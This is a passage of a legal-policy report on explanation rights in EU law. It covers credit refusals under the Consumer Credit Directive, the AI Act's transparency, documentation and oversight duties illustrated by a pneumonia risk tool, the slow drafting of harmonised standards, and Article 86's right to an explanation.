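> Our software gave you 40 points, and you needed 60. Compared with a customer who meets all our conditions, you lost 20 points for your income, 20 for your time at your address, and none for your record of past defaults.

A letter of reasons might read:

> You would have to repay €290 a month, but you have only €170 left after your rent, living costs and car loan. You have lived at your address for 14 months, and we look for three years. You have no past defaults. Our software scores these three facts. Even with no defaults, you need both enough income and three years at your address to reach the 60 points we require. You scored 40, so we have refused your application. Your score may be misleading if our records are wrong or your circumstances are unusual. You can send us corrections or comments and ask a member of staff to review the decision.

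| What Article 18 requires | Letter of attributions | Letter of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and comprehensible | Short, but the meaning of "−20" is unclear | Amounts she can compare with her own records |
| Logic of the processing | Three factors, without the rule that connects them | The factors and the rule |
| Risks of the processing | Missing | Wrong records and unusual circumstances |
| Significance and effects on the decision | The required score, but not whether staff can depart from it | The required score and the option of a review |

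The letter of attributions probably fails, because the bank leaves out the risks and the applicant may conclude that a higher income would be enough. The bank could fix this with a few more sentences. However, the bank does disclose that it gave her address as much weight as her income, so she can object to the use of her address.

She can respond to the reasons in the letter. For example, she might point out that her €210-a-month car loan ends in four weeks, which would leave her €380 a month, enough for the repayments. But her score would rise only to 50, still short of the bank's limit, so the review will help her only if the reviewer is allowed to make an exception.

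### Górski's case for justification

Górski would reject the letter listing attributions even if every number in it were correct. He calls such explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that the lender formally complies but the consumer gains nothing she can use. He argues that developers created explanation methods to improve their own models, whereas a consumer needs to know how to protect her interests.

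Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a result) and the context of justification (the grounds on which they defend it). Explanation methods describe discovery, while the reasoned statement he wants from a bank is a justification. He compares an outside credit score to expert evidence in court. Even a judge who nearly always follows the expert cannot justify a ruling merely by citing the expert's conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a loan decision merely by citing a score.

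His evidence that people cannot use technical explanations comes partly from research with lawyers. They read passages in which an explanation method had highlighted the parts that mattered most to a classifier, and they were unsure what to make of them. Reading three numbers about one's own loan is a different task, so this research supports his claim about borrowers only indirectly. The letters above support it better, because the applicant can act on the bank's reasons without knowing what an attribution is.

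A sound justification for a refusal may not be the reason the model refused. Suppose the bank cuts the address and the scoring rule from its letter of reasons and tells the applicant only that her income does not cover the repayments. This is true and would justify the refusal, because the directive forbids the bank to lend to someone who is unlikely to repay. But even with a sufficient income she would have scored 50, and the software would still have refused her. If she paid off her car loan and applied again, she would get another refusal. She would also never learn about the address rule, the part of the model she has the best chance of contesting.

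The bank could catch this error by running the model again with the stated problem removed. If the result is still a refusal, the letter is incomplete. The applicant cannot run this test herself, but an authority with access to the model could. The directive requires creditors to document their assessment procedures and keep the information they used, so an authority could also compare these records with the letter.

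Górski would keep technical explanations, with staff translating the results for the consumer. He reads the right as covering both explanation and justification. But he also favours describing the overall procedure without disclosing exactly how the model works. That would be risky if it let the bank choose its reasons without checking them against the model. The directive's wording supports a stricter reading, because it entitles the consumer to an explanation of the logic of the automated processing as well as its effects on the decision.

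The check matters even more if software writes the letters. Górski suggests that large language models could draft justifications from the applicant's file and the output of explanation methods. Because such models can present false information as fact, he would add a layer of logical rules based on expert knowledge of the scoring system. These rules could stop a model from inventing a lending condition, but they would also need to test whether the stated reasons account for the refusal. Otherwise, the model could still write the income-only letter, in which every sentence is true.

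### The Hamburg fine

Data protection authorities had already begun to penalise poor explanations under the GDPR. Hamburg's authority, the HmbBfDI, announced in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had fined a financial company €492,000. The company had used automated decisions to refuse credit cards to several customers despite their good credit standing, and when they asked why, it did not give them the information the law requires.

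According to the authority's annual report, HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), the company's answers were so general that customers could not understand the refusals. In the authority's view, when a company collects the data, it must describe the criteria its system uses. If a customer then asks, it must also explain which factors were decisive in her case.

The customers' good credit standing makes this case a useful test of Górski's proposal. A standard justification, such as insufficient income, might have sounded convincing but been wrong, so the company had to find out what had actually determined the decision. Thomas Fuchs, the authority's head, said that when software decides about people, an organisation must be able to explain the main reasons in an understandable way. Together with the report's emphasis on decisive factors, this requires reasons to be both understandable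 and true.

The company worked with HmbBfDI on new wording that makes refusals understandable while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. In return, HmbBfDI reduced the fine considerably, and the company accepted it. This weakens the claim that lenders cannot explain their decisions without revealing their models. However, the report does not quote the wording, so other lenders cannot copy it.

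Before the Hamburg case, Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 over an unexplained credit card refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. The authority's commissioner, Meike Kamp, said companies must justify automated decisions in a valid and comprehensible way. Górski cites the Berlin authority in support of his position. A court in Wiesbaden has since required SCHUFA to disclose the specific factors and weighting behind a refused borrower's score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

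### What banking supervisors want explained

Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and some use their own models to calculate how much. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets out what it expects of these models in a guide. In July 2025, it added a section on machine learning because the industry had asked for clarification (ECB, 2025). The section aims to ensure that machine-learning models are adequately explainable, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). The latest revision, in June 2026, only removed material on an unrelated estimate (ECB, 2026). The ECB describes its supervisory publications as non-binding.

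The consultancy Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026) summarises the expectations. Banks should justify the factors in a machine-learning model, balance its complexity against its explainability, and tailor explanations to each audience. They should document every technical detail needed to reproduce a result, including the random seeds and the order of the data. They should assess their explanation tools at least once a year and, if a tool is itself a model, like LIME's simplified stand-in, document its limitations. Neither Article 18 nor the Hamburg authority's report mentions such checks, although an unreliable tool could lead a bank to give a customer the wrong reason.

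These explanations serve to control the model. A validator might use them to find out why the model's predictions have become unstable, or whether it performs worse on newer loans. The refused applicant could benefit indirectly. If the bank's tests showed that people who had recently moved repaid as reliably as everyone else, she would have a strong argument against the address rule. But the tests are for the bank and its supervisor, and Article 18 does not expressly entitle her to see them.

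The two aims can also conflict. The ECB expects banks to use their internal ratings in lending decisions, and to limit, monitor and justify cases in which staff override a model. This is sensible for a supervisor, because loan officers who approve their favourite customers can undermine a good model. But the applicant with 50 points wants a review in order to get an override. A reviewer who approves her has to document and defend the exception, which takes more explaining than confirming the refusal.

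A supervisor concerned with capital also has more reason to worry about defaults than about wrongful refusals. Wrongful refusals are hard to find in a bank's own data, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Unless it lends to some of them as an experiment, it relies largely on applicants' requests for review to discover that its model is too strict.

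## A clinical support system under the AI Act: transparency by design and technical standards

The AI Act's main duties are closer to what banking supervisors expect than to what a borrower who has been refused credit can demand. They apply while a provider is still designing a high-risk system and mostly serve the organisation that will use it. In a hospital, the doctor rather than the patient has to interpret the output.

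In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that acted on it would have sent these patients home. The researchers chose not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see.

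Suppose a company now sells European hospitals a tool trained on similar records. A 58-year-old woman with asthma comes in with pneumonia. The tool estimates her risk of death at 4 per cent, and the hospital treats patients whose risk is below 5 per cent at home. The company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the woman is the affected person. Because the software informs treatment decisions, it counts as a medical device. A notified body, which is an independent assessor, has to examine it before it goes on sale, and this makes it a high-risk system under Annex I.

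Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues asked intensive-care and emergency clinicians what they needed from such tools (*What Clinicians Want*, 2019). The clinicians wanted to know which facts about the patient had driven a prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgement, and how certain the model was. They also wanted to be warned when it might fall short, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. They valued explanations partly because these helped them justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. The AI Act addresses much of this in three articles, but their wording leaves the company considerable discretion.

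### The technical documentation (Article 11)

The company must draw up technical documentation before it sells the tool, and keep the documentation up to date. It must provide this documentation to the notified body and the authorities, who use it to check compliance. Article 11 does not entitle the hospital or the patient to see it.

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. The company has to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the model optimises and how relevant the different parameters are. It must say where the training data came from and how it selected and labelled them. It also has to report how accurate the system is, including for particular groups of patients, and assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the output.

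The asthma error could easily go undetected despite all this. A list of the most relevant parameters might rank asthma ninth without showing whether it raises or lowers the score. The accuracy figures for patients with asthma would look excellent, because few of them died in the records and the tool predicts that few will die. An assessor would have the best chance of catching the error in the documented assumptions. The tool assumes that future patients will receive the same care as past ones, yet the hospital will use it to decide what care they receive. An assessor who read this could spot the problem without an explanation method, but the company would have to notice the assumption before it could document it.

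Small companies may use simplified documentation. The 2026 amendment extends this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Many makers of medical software will probably qualify. A shorter form is a reasonable concession as long as it keeps the question about assumptions.

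### What the hospital must be able to interpret (Article 13)

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known and foreseeable risks, and arrangements for human oversight.

Three conditional items in the list of instructions come close to requiring an explanation. "Where applicable", the provider must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and must give deployers information that helps them interpret that output. "When appropriate", the provider must state how well the system performs for specific groups. A company whose tool cannot explain anything could argue that the first item does not apply.

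The doctor may not need to know how the model arrived at 4 per cent to interpret the figure. Suppose she reads in the instructions that 41 of 1,000 test patients with scores of about 4 per cent died, and that nearly all those with asthma had been in intensive care. She would then know that the score measures the risk under the usual treatment, so it gives her no reason to send this patient home. A SHAP chart alone would show her that asthma had lowered the score, but not why.

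The article seems to require this kind of information, since following the score without it could endanger patients. But the provider can only warn of a problem it knows about. The hospital might discover the error itself by comparing the tool's advice with its treatment records, although it would need a reason to look.

### What the doctor must be able to do (Article 14)

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build some of the necessary measures into the tool and specify others for the hospital to carry out. The overseer must be able to understand the tool's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The hospital has its own duty under Article 26 to give this task to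 people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The patient should benefit from these arrangements, but nobody owes them to her directly. (The Act's separate right to an explanation covers only systems listed in Annex III.)

Explanation methods appear in Article 14 only as an example. When interpreting the output, the overseer should take into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". If the company supplies none, the overseer may have none to use.

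A SHAP chart could still be useful to the doctor. If it shows that asthma reduced the estimate from 9 to 4 per cent, she is likely to be suspicious, because she knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. She can then admit the patient, even though the chart does not show how the error arose. If the tool had instead learned that arriving on a Sunday lowers the risk, perhaps because the hospital was more cautious at weekends, she might not know what to make of it, because it would not contradict anything she already knows. Experiments on how people use such explanations also give reasons for caution.

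### How Article 13 got its wording

The core sentence of Article 13 was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, with "users" instead of "deployers". The member states' version of December 2022 required that users be able to understand the system and use it appropriately, but no longer mentioned interpreting its output.

Parliament wanted to require much more. The text it adopted in June 2023 would have required providers to use "all technical means available", in line with the state of the art, to make the system's output interpretable. Users were meant to understand in general how the system worked and what data it processed, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected.

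The final article returns to the Commission's sentence. A small part of Parliament's version remains in the requirements for the instructions for use, which must describe any capabilities for explaining the output. Under Parliament's text, the hospital could have asked why the company had not chosen an interpretable model. Caruana and colleagues had built one for pneumonia that was about as accurate as the best black-box models. It shows the effect of each factor as a graph, so a doctor can find the asthma effect and have it removed. Under the final text, the company can sell a black-box model if the hospital can interpret its output in some other way.

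### Whether the Act requires explanation methods

*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti et al., 2023) describes a debate over whether the Act will force providers to replace black-box models with transparent ones, or whether explanation methods might help them comply. The paper, by researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, analyses the proposal as it then stood. It concludes that the proposal relied on transparency, documentation and human oversight, and neither required explanation methods nor banned black boxes. It also notes that explanation methods have technical limitations and are still being researched.

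The final wording supports them, because the legislators did not adopt the stricter text before them and made the item on explaining outputs conditional. The second sentence of Article 13 also ties the degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in one section of the Act. For the hospital, these duties include following the instructions and monitoring the tool, but not explaining decisions to patients.

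The duty in Article 13 covers the design of the system as well as its documentation. If doctors still misread the output after studying the instructions, the company has not met that duty. For some black-box systems, an explanation method may be the only practical way to prevent such misreading. The company must ensure that deployers can interpret the output, but it can choose how to do so.

This freedom makes compliance hard to judge. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci interviewed eight experts, who said that explainability depends on context and audience and named vague regulation as an obstacle. Eight people cannot represent the whole field, but the Act's wording supports their view. *The European commitment to human-centered technology* argues that the criteria for transparency and oversight can be interpreted differently, which could lead to inconsistent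 enforcement. For example, one notified body might accept a good manual, while another might ask for a chart beside each score.

Article 13 also does not say whether the doctor must get a local explanation, which covers a single output, or whether a global one, which covers how the tool works overall, is enough. Participants at a 2022 event summarised in CERRE's *Towards an EU Regulatory Framework for AI Explainability* (2022) considered global explainability well covered by the proposed Act. Global information is enough for an assessor who wants to know how the tool handles asthma, but the doctor also needs to know whether the tool has gone wrong for the patient in front of her.

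The company could settle much of this by giving 30 doctors 20 cases each, including five in which the tool is known to be wrong, and counting how often they follow it. If they did no better with the chart than without it, the chart would contribute little to compliance. The Act requires providers to test their systems but sets no pass mark for this kind of understanding.

### How a harmonised standard works

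The EU intends technical standards to fill in such details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. Recognised European organisations write them at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, these organisations are mainly CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023. The areas it listed include transparency towards users and human oversight, and for the company the process runs roughly as follows:

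1. Experts in JTC 21 write a draft.
2. National standards bodies put it out for public comment and vote on it, a stage known as the enquiry.
3. The committee revises the draft, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
4. The Commission checks whether the standard meets its request and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

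A company that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. In its request, the European Commission explains that this presumption can apply to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include documentation, transparency and oversight. The company may ignore the standard, but it would then have to show by its own arguments that the tool is "sufficiently transparent". An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that a particular system does not comply. Most companies will probably still follow the standards, because that is the easier way to persuade an assessor.

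### The drafts on transparency and oversight

EN 18286, which covers AI providers' quality management systems, is the first published standard in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. The standard concerns how the company organises its work, so the company cannot use it to determine whether a doctor can interpret a score.

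Transparency and human oversight belong to a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229 ("pr" marks a draft). According to the Serbian standards institute ISS, an early plan covered both, along with logging, in a single part. By March 2026 logging had a separate part, but ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still listed transparency and oversight together; each now has its own part.

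| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, and cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, enquiry until 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Types of information for transparency | International standard, proposed for European adoption in 2025 |
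| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Approaches to explainability | International guidance, published in 2025 |

The transparency draft will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* notes that the draft is not specific to any sector, so a company could use it for a pneumonia tool or a credit-scoring system. But a general text can hardly specify what a doctor needs to know about asthma.

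The oversight draft addresses the doctor's problem more directly. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on helping overseers interpret outputs, on training material for them and on testing for automation bias. It distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, stepping in after an alert and monitoring a system continuously, and it lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. For the pneumonia tool, a duty to test for automation bias could matter more than a duty to supply a chart, because a test can show whether doctors notice bad advice.

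ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, have written more directly about explainability. ISO/IEC 22989, the AI terminology standard, defines it roughly as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A note adds that an explanation answers "why?" without arguing that the result was the best. The definition thus leaves out the justification that Górski wants for borrowers. TS 6254 surveys methods for making models explainable and discusses which suit the aims of different groups, such as developers and end users, at different stages of a system's life. ISO/IEC 12792 sorts the information that different people may need about an AI system. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) listed it in June 2025 as a final draft for European adoption.

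A company that follows TS 6254 may build a better tool, but it gets no presumption of conformity, since only a European standard cited in the Official Journal confers one. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, such standards should address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas many international AI standards help organisations manage risks to their own objectives. For example, a hospital software company could manage its own risk with an on-screen disclaimer that does little to protect the patient.

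### Who decides what is sufficient

Suppose JTC 21 wrote that a system is sufficiently transparent if eight out of ten trained overseers interpret its output correctly in a test. Engineers can design the test, but deciding whether it is acceptable for two in ten doctors to misread a risk of death is a value judgement. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned of this problem in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected the standards bodies, private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, to do the real rule-making.

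The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory raised a similar objection with the Commission, pointing out that harmonised standards had previously dealt mainly with product safety. The European Commission (2025) replied that CEN and CENELEC are bodies under private law and that it is not responsible for what they produce or how they produce it. It can only review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. This describes the law accurately but barely addresses the objection, because a final review cannot easily reopen choices that a committee made two years earlier.

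The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. In April 2026 Ombudsman Anjinho (2026) asked to meet Commission officials to find out whether they had legal means to require more openness. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

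Getting access to the texts can be an obstacle. The oversight draft costs at least €105.20 from the German standards institute DIN. In March 2024 the CJEU annulled the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law and the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. But that ruling concerned finished standards, and a patients' group could only influence a standard while it is being drafted.

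Supporters of the system reply that more people take part than critics suggest. Seventeen partner or liaison organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, may comment in JTC 21, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The consumer organisation ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026)). These organisations can raise objections, but only the national standards bodies vote. Taking part also takes time, which a software company can treat as a product expense but a patients' group usually has to fund from its own budget.

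A better reply is that the standard does not replace the law. If the eight-out-of-ten test proved too lenient, an authority could still find that the tool violates Article 13, and a member state or the European Parliament could object to the standard. Without a standard, each company would also make these choices alone and in private. Maxwell's *Meaningful XAI based on user-centric design methodology* suggests that the standards bodies should develop a framework for meaningful explanations based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It would be sensible for the standard to prescribe how to test doctors' understanding and for a public authority to decide what result is good enough. The Act does not explicitly provide for this, but the Commission could do so through guidelines.

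### Late standards and the new dates

CEN and CENELEC were originally supposed to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that their technical board took two decisions that autumn to support JTC 21's work. To save time, CEN and CENELEC also allowed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. This removes a round of voting but gives outsiders one fewer chance to find out what has changed.

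The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the AI Omnibus package. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in May 2026, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. Recital 2 lists the delayed standards among the reasons for the heavier than expected burden on companies, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

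The duties will now start in December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I, whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission had wanted them to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. They adopted the latest possible dates in the Commission's proposal.

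Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and the law's start no longer depends on the slowest drafting group. But the duties will start even if the transparency standard is late again. The company would have to work out for itself what Article 13 requires, which is roughly the situation the delay was meant to prevent. The Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" in place of missing standards. In October 2026, the Commission proposed clarifying when it can use this option and setting clearer deadlines for standards bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

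For the pneumonia tool, the relevant date is 2 August 2028, because it is a medical device. If the company sold it for sorting patients in emergency departments, Annex III would cover it too, and presumably the earlier date would apply. A tool already on the market by the relevant date does not have to comply until the company significantly changes its design, although a stricter rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old version with the asthma error for years without any breach of Articles 11, 13 or 14. Manufacturers would still have to show under medical device law that their products are safe, which might expose the error.

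The date may also become irrelevant for medical software. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of Annex I, where most of the Act's requirements take effect only through later rules under the product laws.

### The Commission's guidance so far

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline of 2 February. As Duball describes, they deal with which systems count as high-risk. One part sets out general principles, a second covers AI in products and a third covers the uses in Annex III. The draft also gives examples, which the Commission describes as neither exhaustive nor final. The company could use the draft to check whether its tool is high-risk, but not to find out how transparent the tool must be.

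The 2026 amendment gives the Commission until August 2027 to publish the final classification guidelines and guidance on how the Act's requirements fit with those of product laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that guidance on monitoring systems after their sale is due by 2 September 2027. None of these deadlines concerns Article 13 or 14. The transparency guidelines that the Commission published in July 2026 are about Article 50, which covers matters such as labelling AI-generated content. Article 96 calls for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 but sets no deadline for them. A company that needs two years to develop and test a medical tool for August 2028 has to choose its model now, with only a draft standard as a guide to how much a doctor must be able to understand.

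## Article 86 of the AI Act: the affected person's right to an explanation

Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions an organisation makes with the help of a high-risk AI system. Unlike the Act's duties on documentation, transparency and oversight, this right belongs to the person the decision affects. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is the only right in the Act that affected people can enforce directly against a deployer.

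Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider the impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. If she asks, the deployer must give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

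### How Parliament brought the right into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no right to an explanation. Parliament added one in 2023 as Article 68c. As Hospes and colleagues quote it, Parliament's version applied to every high-risk system and also covered harm to a person's socio-economic well-being. Deployers would have had to explain the "main parameters" of the decision and the related input data. A separate paragraph made the right independent of the GDPR's provisions on information, access and automated decisions.

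The negotiators narrowed the right to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so the pneumonia patient could use it only if the hospital's tool also counted as an emergency triage system. They removed harm to socio-economic well-being as a ground for requesting an explanation, and the explanation no longer had to cover the input data. They also replaced the paragraph on the right's independence with one under which the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

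They also changed "parameters" to "elements", which may help the people affected. Hospes and colleagues read "elements" as the broader term, because "parameters" suggests technical settings. For example, a recruiter's reason for preferring another candidate is an element of the decision but not a parameter of any model.

The Act's transparency and human oversight requirements do not oblige a deployer to give the affected person any reasons for its decision. The right to an explanation therefore adds to those requirements, although some lawyers think they already make it largely redundant.

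### Which decisions the right covers

In the earlier example, a retailer's AI tool scores 400 CVs for ten jobs and a recruiter reads the top 40. One applicant scores 74 out of 100 and ranks 31st. The recruiter reads her CV and rejects her.

Annex III covers recruitment tools, but Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a preparatory task. The retailer might argue that its ranking only prepares the recruiter's work. This argument would probably fail, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring a CV is profiling because it evaluates a person automatically.

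The retailer could also argue that it did not decide "on the basis of" the ranking, because the recruiter read the CV herself. Recital 171 refers to a decision based "mainly" on the output, and some commentators conclude that the right does not cover decisions the system only helped to prepare. Hospes and colleagues reply that a recital cannot override an article. In their view, the right applies if the output was relevant and played more than a minor part. Their reply does not settle the matter, because "mainly" could be a legitimate clarification of "on the basis of".

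The answer may depend on what the recruiter saw. If the recruiter received the CVs in alphabetical order without scores, the tool only helped this applicant, by getting her into the top 40, and the recruiter alone decided to reject her. If the recruiter saw the scores and invited 15 people, 13 of them from the top 15, the ranking very likely influenced the decision.

The words "they consider" make the applicant's own view of the harm relevant. She should have little difficulty here, because losing a job opportunity is serious and she may suspect discrimination. Hospes and colleagues think purely financial harm can infringe fundamental rights, depending on its type and extent, but other commentators disagree. Commentators also disagree about whether a small company refused a loan could use the right. The Act's entry on credit scoring mentions only natural persons, which makes such a claim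 difficult.

*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* points out a circularity. People often want an explanation to find out whether an AI system affected them, yet they must already know something about its effect to claim one. Article 26 should help, because it obliges deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Recital 93 adds that deployers should tell them about their right to an explanation.

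The retailer owes the explanation even though another company built the tool. It is less clear who owes it if a recruitment agency ranks the applicants and sells the retailer a shortlist, because the agency is then the deployer but the retailer makes the decision. Hospes and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a phone company buys a credit score. They think the customer can probably ask the credit agency for an explanation, since the score may count as a decision, as it did in the SCHUFA case. On that reasoning, the job applicant could learn from the recruitment agency how it scored her, but perhaps not why the retailer preferred others.

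The right does not cover critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III). If software cut off the electricity in one street but not the next during a shortage, the residents could not use Article 86 to ask why. Recital 171 gives no reason for this exception.

### What the retailer must tell her

Explaining the system's role is the easier part. According to Hospes and colleagues, the deployer should say at what stage it used the system and for what purpose, how much the output determined, what freedom the staff had to depart from it, and how they used that freedom in this case. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to pin down. For the rejected applicant, a thin and a full reading might produce these answers:

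| | Thin reading | Full reading |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | Software ranked the applications, and a recruiter made the final choice. | Software gave you 74 points and ranked you 31st of 400. The recruiter read the top 40 CVs, saw the scores and was free to depart from them. She invited 15 people, 13 of them from the top 15. |
| Main elements of the decision | Other candidates were a better match for the job. | The software scores experience, qualifications and continuity of employment. A 14-month gap cost you 14 points, and without it you would have come ninth. The recruiter noted that you had not managed a team. |
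| Data used | Your CV. | Your CV, including the dates of your previous jobs. |

Suppose the gap was maternity leave. The full answer would let the applicant object that the tool penalises mothers. If she gets only the less detailed answer, she may conclude that she needs more experience, apply to the same retailer next year and be rejected again.

The drafting history somewhat supports the thin reading, because the legislators removed the parameters and the input data from the draft. Hospes and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Hacker, who thinks deployers do not generally have to reveal which input features most influenced an output, unless these belong to the main elements of the decision. Hospes and colleagues themselves would include the data, the main factors and their weighting in the explanation, because weights can reveal discrimination. Recital 171 supports their view, since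 it requires an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights.

The full reading is more convincing for the employment gap, because without that information the applicant cannot tell that she may have a discrimination claim. It is less certain that she could insist on knowing her exact rank or how many people the recruiter invited from the top 15. The missing reference to input data matters less in her case because her CV is personal data, which she can request under the GDPR, although that alone would not show which dates the software had used.

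*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* distinguishes an explanation under the GDPR, which should reveal the logic of the system, from one under Article 86, which should reveal why a human relied on its output or did not. A SHAP chart of the 74 points would therefore cover only part of what the retailer must explain. In this respect, Article 86 comes closer than the GDPR to requiring the justification that Górski wants for borrowers.

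But the retailer also needs to check the recruiter's reason. Perhaps she hardly considered anyone ranked below 20th and wrote the note about managing a team afterwards. The retailer cannot rerun her decision as it could a model's, but it can compare how she treated other candidates. If she invited five people from the top 15 who had also never managed a team, her note does not explain the rejection and the ranking probably does. The applicant cannot make this comparison because she does not have the other CVs.

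The retailer also depends on its supplier. If the tool reports only a total score, the retailer cannot know that the gap lowered it by 14 points. Hospes and colleagues therefore treat sufficient transparency under Article 13 as a precondition for a good answer under Article 86. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests a format that could serve both articles, a card that clearly communicates explanations of individual outputs. The card would help explain the score, but the retailer would still have to add what the recruiter did with it.

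### Exceptions and rights elsewhere in EU law

Paragraph 2 allows exceptions and restrictions under EU or national law. A member state might, for example, let a tax authority withhold details of a fraud model during an investigation. National restrictions must comply with EU law. In the D&B case, the CJEU rejected a general exclusion for trade secrets. Hospes and colleagues therefore think a company probably cannot cite trade secrets to refuse an entire explanation under Article 86.

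Paragraph 3 limits the right to cases where EU law does not "otherwise" provide for it. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, concludes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Hospes and colleagues think the two rights can coexist because their content differs. For instance, the GDPR does not expressly require an account of the system's role. They concede that the removal of Parliament's paragraph on independence counts against this view.

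The words "only to the extent" support a middle reading, in which Article 86 adds whatever the other right leaves out. That reading would make little difference to the 360 applicants whose CVs nobody read. Software alone rejected them, so the GDPR probably covers them and the system's role is obvious. The applicant in 31st place needs Article 86 more, because a recruiter read her CV and the retailer can therefore argue that the decision was not solely automated. Borrowers will mostly rely on the Consumer Credit Directive.

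### Enlightenment 4.0 and the demands of consumers and companies

Enlightenment 4.0 is an Austrian project to put Article 86 into practice. The ministry responsible for consumer protection commissioned it from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center in Vienna, which worked on it from June 2024 to April 2025. The project produced the legal report by Hospes and colleagues, as well as separate manuals for consumers and businesses that drew on workshops with both groups. The consumer manual covers what people can request, which questions they can ask and what they can do about a poor answer. The business manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center (2025) includes sections on answering requests and informing people about the right.

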